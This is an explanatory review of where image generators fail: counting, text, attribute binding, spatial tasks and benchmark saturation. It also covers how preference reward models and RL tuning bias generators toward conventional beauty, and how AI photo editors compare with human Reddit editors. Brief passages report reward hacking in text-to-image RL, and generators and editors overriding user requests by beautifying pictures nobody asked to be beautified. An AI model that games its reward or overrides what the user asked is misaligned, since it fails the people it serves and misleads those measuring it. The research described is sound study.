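| Quantity and precision | 35 objects, or an exact angle | 17.1 (27.0) | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| Physics | Water jets landing at the right distances | 13.1 (33.8) | 8.1 | 25.0 |
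| Space and 3D | Three-point perspective | 11.2 (30.7) | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| World knowledge | National flags | 10.5 (29.5) | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| All tasks | | 23.9 (40.0) | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The overall scores are fairly stable. A second run of GPT-Image-2.5 gave a strict score of 14.2. Scores for single categories vary more (symbols fell from 20.5 to 13.5), so small differences between them mean little. The automatic grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. When the grader couldn't find the evidence, Hu and colleagues left the task out of that generator's score, which happened more often with weaker generators. If the omitted images were mostly bad, the true gap between strong and weak generators is wider than the measured one.

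### What rewriting can fix

Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0 and its relaxed score from 29.6 to 48.9, well above Nano Banana Pro's scores on the original prompts. Hidden rewriting did harm in the copying experiments because the rewriter had to guess at details the person had left out, whereas here it mostly has to infer what the prompt already implies.

For the dice, a rewriter can do the arithmetic and specify sixteen sixes and seven fives. The image network still has to draw 23 dice, but it no longer has to work out their values. A language model can also write twelve lines ending in "-ation", so that the image network only has to draw the text. Hidden calculation and text, the two categories where a rewriter can do most of the calculation or writing, gained 49 and 32 points.

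Prompt rewriting did not improve results on spatial tasks. Their strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, and their relaxed score hardly changed (34.6 to 34.3). This is probably because these tasks require particular geometry rather than an answer that fits into a sentence. Even if a rewriter explains three-point perspective at length, the network still has to make all the edges converge correctly. Hu and colleagues designed their tasks with this in mind, telling their agent to avoid any task whose final picture could be described in words, because a language model would solve it by rewriting the prompt.

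The choice of rewriter matters too. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for this purpose, left the strict score at 15.1.

Language models did better still when they wrote code to draw the pictures. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a web page for each prompt and could search the web for facts, had a strict overall score of 40.5 and scored 40.8 on quantity. Code can repeat a shape exactly 37 times. The results were less attractive, averaging 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Code may well be the better tool for a chart or a technical diagram.

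### Older tests are nearly full

Results look very different on GenEval, the checklist test from 2023, where Hu and colleagues note that top scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. Its prompts include at most four of any object. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 23 generators, all of which score at least 0.98 on drawing a single object, but counting scores range from 0.34 to 0.91 even on this easy test.

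Many of the remaining errors may be grading mistakes. *EPIC* (2026) reports an audit of 227 pictures that GenEval's software had marked wrong, in which GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. *GenEval* (2023) reports that the software agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. At scores around 0.9, the test can no longer reliably tell good generators apart. The audit covered only pictures marked wrong, so it doesn't show how many wrong pictures the software passes.

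Neither test measures how often ordinary requests fail. GenEval's prompts are simpler than most people's, and Hu and colleagues chose theirs to be difficult. They say their scores do not represent performance on easy prompts. One prompt they rejected as too easy describes a still life of eight objects, with a red cup to the left of a blue book and seven more relations, such as a pink eraser inside a white bowl. In an informal trial, GPT-Image-2 drew it correctly but Seedream did not, which suggests that at least one leading generator can now handle this prompt easily.

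In tests of intermediate difficulty, accuracy falls quickly as requests become more complex. Abraham and colleagues asked four generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, for scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and had people mark every object in the resulting images. The best generator satisfied 98% of requests about single objects but 53% of the most complex ones, such as rules about how every object of one kind must relate to others. It succeeded 84% of the time with prompts that set one condition and 20% of the time with prompts that set several.

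Some of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If each condition had an independent 84% chance of being met, all six would be met 35% of the time. The real figure is lower, perhaps because the conditions interfere with each other, or because one very hard condition can make a prompt fail.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing real work in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, which uses 1,000 prompts they developed with professional artists. They consider basic prompt following largely saturated. GPT Image 2 led all 18 generators and scored about 66 for following the prompt, on a scale where 0 means a clear defect, 60 means no visible defect and 100 means excellent. This average doesn't show how many pictures had a defect, so the ordinary failure rate remains unknown.

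### Lettering

Of the 56 qualities in that test, the generators differ most in how accurately they produce text. Current generators usually get a short title right. They make more mistakes as the number of separate pieces of text grows, but the increase is much smaller than it used to be. On a test of posters, adverts and street views, Chen and colleagues report that FLUX.1-dev, from 2024, got 61% of words right with two pieces of text and 43% with five. Their own generator got 89% right with two and 86% with five.

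A generator that gets most words right can still be unlikely to produce a usable poster. Chen and colleagues report an average score of 87.5% per word for their generator. At that rate, a twelve-word poster would be free of errors only about 20% of the time if each word failed independently. The real figure should be higher, because errors probably cluster in the same pictures. Scores also vary by language. GPT-Image 1, from 2025, scored 0.956 on long English texts and 0.619 on Chinese ones.

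### Attributes on the wrong object

When a prompt mentions two objects and two colours, attention can attach a colour to the wrong object. For example, a position where the blue book is starting to form might have a match score of 2.0 for "blue" and 1.6 for "red". If these were the only words, softmax would turn the scores into weights of 0.60 and 0.40, so the position would draw heavily on both colours. A slightly worse match for "blue" would put "red" ahead. The next step starts from the resulting slightly red patch and is likely to build on it. Real networks have many layers that can correct such a mistake, and the better networks usually do.

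In the GenEval scores that Chen and colleagues list, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.79 when one object needed a colour, but 0.45 when two objects each needed their own. Chen and colleagues' generator had a smaller drop, from 0.93 to 0.84.

Image generators can also get roles wrong. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested DALL-E 3 on prompts such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit" and then swapped the animals. Raters accepted fewer of the swapped pictures. Swapping made a large difference for "chasing" but almost none for "near" and "touching", where the order of the objects doesn't change the meaning. The generator evidently relied on what usually happens. It also did better on sentences to which a language model assigned a higher probability, although the correlation was tiny (0.09).

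### Rare captions and crowded scenes

A network learns what "left of" or "nine" means from captions, where some words are much rarer than others. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, searched a sample of the captions in LAION-2B, a public collection that developers have used to train many generators. "In front of" appeared more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of". Stable Diffusion 3 also tended to draw a given count more accurately when more captions mentioned it.

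That correlation could arise because pictures of nine things are rarer than pictures of two, or because they are more crowded. To separate these explanations, Jeong and colleagues trained small generators from scratch on rendered spheres and cubes. Some training sets showed every colour, position or count equally often, and others were as uneven as the real captions.

Unbalanced training data mattered less than expected. With only two objects in each picture, the generators got colours and positions right more than 90% of the time, whatever the balance. Accuracy on counts from one to ten fell and then recovered as the training set grew. It was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures, because the generators had memorised them. It collapsed with 10,000 or 50,000, which were too many to memorise but too few for the generators to learn to count. It recovered at 100,000, largely regardless of balance.

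Crowding mattered more. Adding extra objects to the colour and position tasks also lowered accuracy with 10,000 pictures, though less than for counting. Confining the objects in the counting task to fixed places raised accuracy sharply.

Generators also struggled with combinations that never appeared in training. The training pictures might include red spheres and groups of seven objects, but never seven red spheres. As the researchers withheld more combinations, accuracy on the missing ones fell, most of all for positions. Wrong counts were usually off by one, while wrong positions followed no clear pattern. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that small generators learn position last.

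These generators were tiny and their pictures simple. But when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 pictures that were more realistic, it got better at positions and worse at counting. Training on more examples of nine objects may therefore help less than one would expect from the caption statistics alone.

### Fifty-one raccoons

Generators that receive the prompt "generate 51 raccoons" often draw far fewer. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, explain part of the shortfall by objects that merge when they land in the same place. They treat the picture as $M$ regions, each with room for one distinct object, and drop $n$ objects into them at random. The first object can go anywhere. The second avoids it with probability $1 - 1/M$, the third avoids both with probability $1 - 2/M$, and so on. This gives

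$$P(\text{no merging}) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{M}\right), \qquad \text{expected loss} \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

The loss grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, because any two of them can collide. If a picture has 200 regions, ten raccoons all stay separate about 80% of the time, and the average loss is 0.2 of a raccoon. With 51 raccoons, all stay separate about one time in a thousand, and the average loss is about six.

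Coordinating where objects go reduces the loss. If each object goes in an empty region with probability $\lambda$ and lands at random otherwise, the expected loss is about $1-\lambda$ times what it would be with fully random placement, and a perfect grid has no loss.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote 640,000 prompts with counts from 1 to 100 and tested nine systems. These were five commercial ones (from OpenAI, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok), the open models SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev], and two methods designed to control counts or keep several subjects apart, CountGen and Bounded Attention. Their score is 1 minus the relative error, with a floor of zero, so 40 raccoons instead of 51 would score 0.78 if the detectors counted perfectly. These are the average scores for prompts with one kind of object:

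| System | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| CountGen | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.129 |

The commercial systems followed the same pattern. The best scored below 0.75 for counts up to 25, and none exceeded 0.16 for counts above 75. Some of these results are old, since DALL-E 3 made the OpenAI pictures in early 2025. Scores for counts above 50 are also rough, because people counting the same crowded picture often disagreed.

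When a prompt asks for two kinds of object, an image can have the right total but the wrong number of each. If the prompt asks for three cats and two dogs, a picture of five cats has the right total. Wadhwa and colleagues score each kind of animal separately. The cat count is off by two thirds of the number requested and the dog count by all of it, so the score is $1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}+1\right) = \frac{1}{6}$.

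Prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 for objects in a scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement. The collision model predicts this ranking, but grids may also make objects larger or easier for the detectors to count. The researchers don't claim that merging is the only cause.

Yue and Vance (2026) point out in *Same Layout, Different Count* that scores based on relative error can mislead. For requests between 12 and 30, a generator that always drew 16 objects would have an average relative error of 0.27, while one that followed the number loosely could have 0.38. So they kept the seed fixed, changed only the number in the prompt, and checked whether a larger number produced more objects. People who didn't know the request counted 3,088 of the pictures.

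When prompts requested two to eight objects, all five open models in the test usually drew more as the requested number rose. Above ten, their results diverged. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein] loosely followed the number up to 25. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew four to nine objects whatever number the prompt gave, and changing that number altered the count about as much as changing the seed. FLUX.1-dev typically drew only one or two objects when the prompt requested thirty. Merging can't explain FLUX.1-dev's low count, because in the collision model, requesting more objects never reduces the expected number of visible ones.

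When Yue and Vance started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from noise that already contained a faint grid with the right number of objects, it drew the right count in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. The picture therefore had enough room for the objects, and the model could draw the right number once something other than the number word had set each object's position. Placing objects with boxes relies on the same idea.

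## Requests for blurred, ugly or sad pictures

Some generators turn a prompt for a blurred, gloomy or badly composed picture into a sharp and cheerful one. A blurred photograph should be easy to request because it needs no counting or exact placement. The likely cause is that developers train generators to please an average viewer, which gives them a default taste.

### From ratings to a reward model

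Developers can't ask people to judge every picture a generator makes during training, so they train a reward model to predict the judgments. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent one. For most of the data, annotators saw two pictures for the same prompt and chose the one they preferred, considering beauty, match to the prompt and overall coherence. Including choices collected from Midjourney users, the dataset has 1.17 million comparisons.

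A reward model of this kind takes in a picture and its prompt and produces a score $r$. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the first picture:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

An image that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises the chance to 95%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. HPSv3 also estimates how uncertain each score is.

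Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to rank image generators, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with people's own. On individual pairs of pictures from their test set, its scores matched people's preferences 77% of the time. But HPSv3 combines beauty and match to the prompt into one score, so a beautiful picture that ignores the prompt can outscore an ugly one that follows it.

### From a reward model to a tuned generator

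Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe a common way of tuning a generator with such scores. The generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, and the reward model scores them. The training program then compares each score $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to produce those with a negative one, where $A_i$ is a picture's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the prompt asks for a blurred street, and four pictures score 9, 10, 11 and 14. Their values of $A_i$ are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. If the picture that scored 14 is the only sharp one, the generator becomes more likely to draw sharp streets when people ask for blurred ones.

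Slightly simplified, the aim of the whole process is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,c)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R(x,c)$ is the reward for picture $x$ and prompt $c$, $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the generator in training has moved from the original, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. With no other constraints, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each picture by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales so the probabilities add up to one.

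Tuning a generator with a reward model can almost eliminate the images a minority prefers. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a sharp picture of a street and 20% a soft one, and the original generator makes each half the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the sharp picture higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned generator makes sharp pictures 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it makes about a million sharp pictures for every soft one.

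HPSv3's training data had already lost some of the disagreement among people. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. The real photographs in the data were those an older aesthetic model scored in the top 10% of each category. These are reasonable ways to remove careless answers, but they also remove pictures that careful people disagree about.

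Researchers differ over how much the penalty matters. When Liu and colleagues left it out while tuning on human preferences, picture quality didn't drop but variety collapsed. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, saw little difference without it and omit it by default. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking (raising the score in ways that don't improve the picture) in a FLUX.2 model, without lowering any final rewards.

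The choice of reward can also matter a good deal. Xue and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, an earlier model in the HPSv3 series, and got "oily" pictures. The score on GenEval, the checklist test of objects and positions, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a second reward for how well the picture matched the prompt, as measured by CLIP, made the pictures more natural and raised GenEval to 0.687. But combining rewards won't necessarily cancel out their faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used reward models each introduce their own biases, and that all of them fail to penalise structural defects in pictures.

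### Three hundred scenes made unpleasant

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a prompt asks for something most raters would mark down. They use "wide-spectrum aesthetics" to mean deliberate departures from conventional beauty, such as clashing colours, blur or negative emotion. The term excludes accidental errors and doesn't imply unsafe content.

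Researchers took 300 captions of everyday scenes from COCO, a public image collection. For each caption, they picked two to four of twelve qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for a negative version of each. One rewritten caption asked for a red double-decker bus "barely visible" in a dim street that should evoke loneliness and anxiety. Another turned a table set for a meal into a blur of noise and broken objects.

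Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. A vision-language model then judged whether the second picture showed the requested qualities better than the first. Even a small advantage counted as a success, but a tie did not.

The table also gives average HPSv3 scores for the ordinary and altered pictures. Guo and colleagues calculated both against the original caption, so a much lower score for the altered picture suggests that the generator followed the prompt.

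| Generator | Tuning | HPSv3, ordinary | HPSv3, altered | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Probably some already | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56% |
| DanceFlux | General taste, match to prompt | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36% |
| PrefFlux | Complex instructions | 13.0 | 10.2 | 60% |
| Flux Krea | One company's taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 78% |
| SDXL | Base model | 8.5 | 4.4 | 72% |
| Playground 2.5 | General taste | 11.3 | 7.1 | 58% |
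| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 11.7 | 6.5 | 71% |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | General taste | 13.5 | 10.7 | 69% |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Objects and positions | 11.5 | 6.6 | 72% |
| Nano Banana | Closed model | 12.1 | 2.7 | 99% |

DanceFlux is FLUX.1-dev tuned with Xue and colleagues' method, using rewards from both HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the altered prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. The CLIP reward had rescued its GenEval score but was evidently not enough to prevent this.

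The other two generators tuned for general taste gave less uniform results. Playground 2.5 succeeded clearly less often than SDXL. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, another reward model, made no detectable difference to its success rate (p = 0.57), but it made the altered pictures more conventionally attractive, raising their HPSv3 score from 6.5 to 10.7. The tuned version's pictures therefore usually changed in the requested direction, but by less than the untuned version's.

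Guo and colleagues also gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea ugly pictures that Nano Banana had successfully made, and had them rework the pictures with the same altered prompts. Both made the pictures more conventional, with HPSv3 scores rising by 3.1 points for DanceFlux and 2.2 for Flux Krea. The next section covers unrequested beautifying in ordinary photo edits.

### Which part of the tuning is at fault

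Nano Banana's 99% shows that an image generator can make these pictures. It also scored 12.1 on ordinary captions, about the same as FLUX.1-dev, so its wider range didn't make its ordinary pictures worse. Google hasn't published how it trained the model, so we can't tell from this result which training choices made the difference.

Among the open models, Flux Krea did best in its family, although its developers also tuned it on preferences. They used their own taste instead of the public's, and one of their aims was to avoid a recognisable AI look. According to Guo and colleagues, the Krea team argued that averaging many people's tastes produces a compromise that satisfies nobody. But Flux Krea also started from a rawer version of the model than FLUX.1-dev, which may explain its success just as well. Success rates were slightly higher after tuning for instructions instead of beauty, as in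 PrefFlux and the GenEval version of Stable Diffusion.

The problem therefore seems to come from tuning models heavily towards a general taste. Preference tuning that stops earlier or has a different target may do little harm. The paper's title refers to universal aesthetic alignment, and the evidence supports a criticism of that better than a criticism of alignment in general.

### Low marks for the right picture

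If the reward is the cause, reward models should score the wrong picture higher even when they have the altered prompt. Guo and colleagues gave each model an altered prompt with the ordinary and altered pictures, and checked whether the better match got the higher score. It did 38% of the time with HPSv3, 57% with HPSv2.1 and 85% with PickScore. The rate was 97% for BLIP, a model that matches text and pictures, and 91% for CLIP, both without preference tuning, so the prompts were evidently simple enough for a small model to match.

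Most of the other published figures from this test imply that the altered, uglier picture was the right answer in roughly nine cases out of ten, so always choosing it would have scored nearly as well as BLIP did. The same imbalance makes HPSv3's 38% a worse result, because it means that HPSv3 mostly gave the conventional picture the higher score.

In a narrower test of emotion, Nano Banana made pictures of happy faces, then edited them to look angry, afraid or sad. The edits were meant to change nothing else. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 picked the matching face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. In one example on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, the happy face scored 14.6 and the angry one 11.4. The preference formula turns that gap into a prediction that 96% of people would choose the happy face,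 which is hard to believe if they had asked for an angry one.

The bias also appears in generated pictures. When a mostly neutral prompt mentioned the requested emotion only once, DanceFlux usually produced a neutral or even a happy face. On BLIP's rating of how well the pictures showed each emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear, 0.36 for sadness and 0.61 for happiness, while FLUX.1-dev scored about 0.5 on all four.

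Guo and colleagues then scored real art, using factual captions from a language model. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23. Nano Banana's images for ordinary captions averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so *The Scream* scored 2.3 standard deviations below that average. Even an inoffensive flower study by Renoir scored 8.44. The researchers also scored about 10,000 artworks from a public dataset, and some reward models rated them below the output of very early generators such as DALL-E mini.

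The paintings are weaker evidence than the faces. Reward models learn mostly from generated pictures and photographs, so a scanned painting may score badly simply because it differs from those images. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter much, because a generator tuned on these scores will learn to avoid such styles either way. That is a fair point about consequences, but in making it they give up the claim that the scores measure a dislike of unconventional art.

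Most of the evidence comes from AI judges. A language model wrote the altered prompts, a smaller related model judged the pictures, and an AI judge's choices also served as the right answers for the reward models. The researchers trained the small judge on human ratings of separate qualities such as lighting, and it never saw the prompts, which should keep it from rewarding a picture just for seeming to match its prompt. It could still misjudge blur or gloom in the same way across all ten generators. The prompts are also extreme, and few photographers who want a soft focus would ask for chaotic, unfinished visual noise. The success rates are better for comparing generators than for predicting how often an artist's own request will fail.

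### The case for a pleasing default

When a prompt doesn't specify how a picture should look, a look that most people like will disappoint the fewest people. Xue and colleagues had artists compare pictures that FLUX.1-dev made from 240 prompts before and after tuning, and the artists consistently preferred the tuned ones. So even professionals may be happy with the default look when they haven't asked for anything else.

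Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general taste by default, but they object when it overrides what the user has written. They compare this to a photo-editing program refusing to blur a picture, which would seem absurd. They also argue that a minority with unusual requests shouldn't get worse results for the majority's convenience, and that this trade-off is unnecessary, since Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image do well on both common and unusual requests. They want users to be able to turn the aesthetic tuning down or off.

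This seems right, and it makes the dispute smaller than phrases in the paper such as "aesthetic authoritarianism" suggest. If someone asks for a blurred picture, a sharp one is a failure to follow instructions, even though the cause is taste. The researchers also suspect that developers suppress unpleasant pictures to protect their reputations, but none of these experiments tests motives.

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper from the same conference, argues that fitting reward models to present taste suppresses new movements in art, which have historically begun with rejection. It gives the example of a reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s, which would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting and been correct about the taste of the time. Early rejection is a poor guide to merit, since plenty of rejected pictures were bad, but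 the example does show that a reward model can predict taste accurately and still be a poor measure of artistic merit.

### Attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) examines how the attractiveness of faces affects the ratings that reward models learn from. In the study, 47 people each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, they rated how attractive each face was.

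Generation errors can't explain how people ranked the two real photographs in each set against each other, since neither has any. People tended to place the one they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge quality (p = 0.0018), and the effect was stronger when they judged by aesthetic preference. They rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced some of those ratings.

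Public leaderboards use similar choices, asking people which of two generators' pictures is better and turning the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' preferences to simulate a contest between less attractive real faces and more attractive generated ones. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 Elo points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points on a 100-point scale, against 34). The researchers designed these contests to expose a weakness, so the 124-point lead is not an estimate of the error in any existing leaderboard.

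They found the same bias in reward models. They used an editing model to alter 40 facial features one at a time in 100 pictures and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. Such edits can change more than one thing at a time, but HPSv3's scores also rose with attractiveness on two sets of real photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in each.

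The fifth model, ImageReward, had a correlation of only 0.30, possibly because its annotators were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, with less emphasis on personal taste.

In another test, a program repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 preference score for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps. The generator could draw what the prompt asked for, but raising the score made the images match the prompt less. Tuning generators on preference scores also made the faces they drew more attractive, younger and more often female.

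A correction to the scores removes much of the bias. Mannering and colleagues estimate each face's attractiveness with a separate model, then adjust the reward model's score to depend on attractiveness as little as possible while changing the score no more than necessary. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. They calibrated the correction on prompts that don't mention looks, so it doesn't teach a reward model to favour an unattractive face when someone asks for one. It also inherits any bias in the model that estimates attractiveness. The researchers have more confidence in changing the annotators' task, because asking annotators to judge image quality instead of aesthetic preference produced less biased data.

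## Human and AI edits of the same Reddit requests

Someone who wants an existing photograph changed also wants most of it to stay the same, so an editor can go wrong by changing too much as well as too little. Reddit's r/PhotoshopRequest forum has a long public record of such requests. People post a photo, describe the change they want, and get edits from strangers, some of whom work for tips or small fees.

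To compare AI editors with people, Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks*, collected about 83,000 requests and 305,000 human edits posted on a Reddit forum between 2013 and early 2025. More than half of the requests concerned people, including their faces, bodies and clothes. The most common edit, at 33% of the total, was deleting something, such as a photobomber, a signpost or a patch of acne. An earlier dataset, *REALEDIT* (2025), was built from the same forum to train an editing model.

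### A blind test on 328 requests

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, sort the requests by how many different results would satisfy them. On the forum, 56% of requests were precise, allowing essentially one result (such as removing red-eye), 28% were intermediate, allowing several (a dramatic sky), and 16% were open-ended, allowing a great many (a fantasy landscape). For the test, the researchers randomly sampled 114 precise, 101 intermediate and 113 open-ended requests, so open-ended requests are much more common in the test than on the forum.

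Each request came with about five human edits, and Taesiri and colleagues added seven AI edits per request. The main AI editors, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ByteDance's SeedEdit, worked from both the original request and a simplified version. The other AI edits came from 46 models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Many of these were specialised tools such as object erasers. Some edits are missing because of safety filters and limited access. SeedEdit, which its developers ran for the study, covered only 274 of the 328 requests.

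The 122 raters came from two universities and one other institution in North America, and a third of them were professional image editors. They saw the original photo, the request, and a randomly paired human edit and AI edit, without being told which was which. They chose the edit that better fulfilled the request or called it a tie. They cast 4,359 votes across 10,405 possible pairs, so most pairs received no votes.

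The test was not perfectly blind. In one example, where someone wanted a logo recoloured in shades of gold, the human edit had its maker's watermark across it.

The table shows the percentage of votes for each outcome.

| Requests | Human edit preferred | AI edit preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.0 | 25.8 | 8.2 |
| Precise | 70.1 | 21.1 | 8.8 |
| Intermediate | 67.6 | 25.3 | 7.1 |
| Open-ended | 60.9 | 30.7 | 8.4 |
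| Zoom | 85.3 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Crop | 81.4 | 15.5 | 3.1 |
| Delete | 65.1 | 26.3 | 8.6 |
| Apply a filter or style | 60.4 | 30.6 | 9.0 |

### Where the figure of one third comes from

Taesiri and colleagues also estimate that AI could handle 33.35% of the forum's requests. For each type of edit $v$, such as deleting or recolouring, they added the AI editors' wins and ties, then weighted the result by how common that type is on the forum:

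$$\sum_v D_v A_v = 33.35\%$$

Here $D_v$ is the edit type's share of edits on the forum, and $A_v$ is the share of votes in which the AI edit won or tied. Deleting contributes the most. It makes up 32.9% of edits, and AI edits won or tied 34.9% of the votes on it, which adds 0.329 × 34.9 = 11.5 percentage points.

The estimate is higher than the 25.8% preference rate because it counts ties. AI editors won or tied 34.0% of all votes before weighting, so weighting by type of edit lowered the figure slightly. Weighting by how open-ended the requests were would instead give about 32%.

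The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a share of votes, not the share of requests that AI can satisfy. A tie between two bad edits counts as a success, and an AI edit that loses to a human one may still be good enough for the person who requested it. Raters only compared the two edits, so the votes don't measure how often either was acceptable.

The paper's abstract attributes the figure to "the best AI editors", but the calculation pools all the AI editors in the study. About 41% of the votes were on the Hugging Face models, including InstructPix2Pix from 2023, which won less than 10% of its comparisons. SeedEdit, the best editor of early 2025, won or tied 46% of its votes. Applying the study's weights to SeedEdit alone suggests that, by the study's standard, it could handle about 45% of the requests rather than a third.

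### Why precise requests went worse

People's lead over AI was 49 percentage points on precise requests and 30 on open-ended ones. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that raters care more about originality than detail when a request is open-ended. The difference probably also arises because an image generator typically redraws the whole picture, while a person using Photoshop can leave most of the pixels untouched. When the request is to remove a lamppost, any other change is unrequested, but a request for a fantasy scene leaves much less to preserve.

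The results for cropping and zooming fit this explanation. Cropping a photo by hand takes a few seconds and can't alter anyone's face, yet cropping was among the AI editors' worst tasks.

The gap between AI and human edits also depends on how well the people did. Almost anyone with the right software can crop a photo properly, but a volunteer's fantasy landscape may be poor. The gap could therefore narrow on open-ended requests partly because the human edits are weaker.

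For a few kinds of request, raters preferred edits by SeedEdit, the best AI editor, to edits by people. They did so by 54.0% to 41.4% for filters and styles, and by 49.1% to 41.2% for animals. These leads are uncertain because they rest on 87 and 165 votes.

### Misread requests and altered faces

AI edits lost most often because the model misunderstood the request (43%). For the gold logo, the AI editor returned a palette of gold shades and no logo. But when AI edits won, it was usually because they followed the request more accurately than the human edit did (72%). People on the forum evidently also misread requests or ignore parts of them fairly often.

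Simplifying the requests made little difference to the models' win rates, even though forum posts contain typos, jokes and background stories that might confuse a model. SeedEdit's win rate rose from 36.2% to 39.5% and GPT-4o's fell from 33.6% to 32.1%, changes small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the simplified versions, may also have removed details that mattered.

AI editors also often changed people's faces so much that they no longer looked like the same person. This was most pronounced with GPT-4o and got worse with successive edits, as the next section discusses. Across all the AI editors, raters preferred the AI edit for 32.9% of requests about animals and 24.3% of those about people. Raters can probably spot a changed human face more easily than a changed dog, though the dog's owner might object to changes that a rater wouldn't notice.

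### Improvements nobody asked for

AI editors also tended to make their subjects better looking. They smoothed skin, tidied the faces of pets, and even repaired damaged eyes when the request was only to remove something else. The default taste described in the previous section seems to affect editing too.

Taesiri and colleagues measured the tendency with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is. The original photos averaged 5.32, the human edits 5.18 and the AI edits 5.56. Some people do ask for a better-looking photo, which could raise the score, but the human editors answered the same requests and their edits scored slightly lower than the originals.

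Making the photo more attractive did little to help the AI edit win votes. Taesiri and colleagues found that the AI edit had a higher aesthetic score than the original photo in 68.2% of the comparisons it won and 64.6% of those it lost.

### AI judges and people

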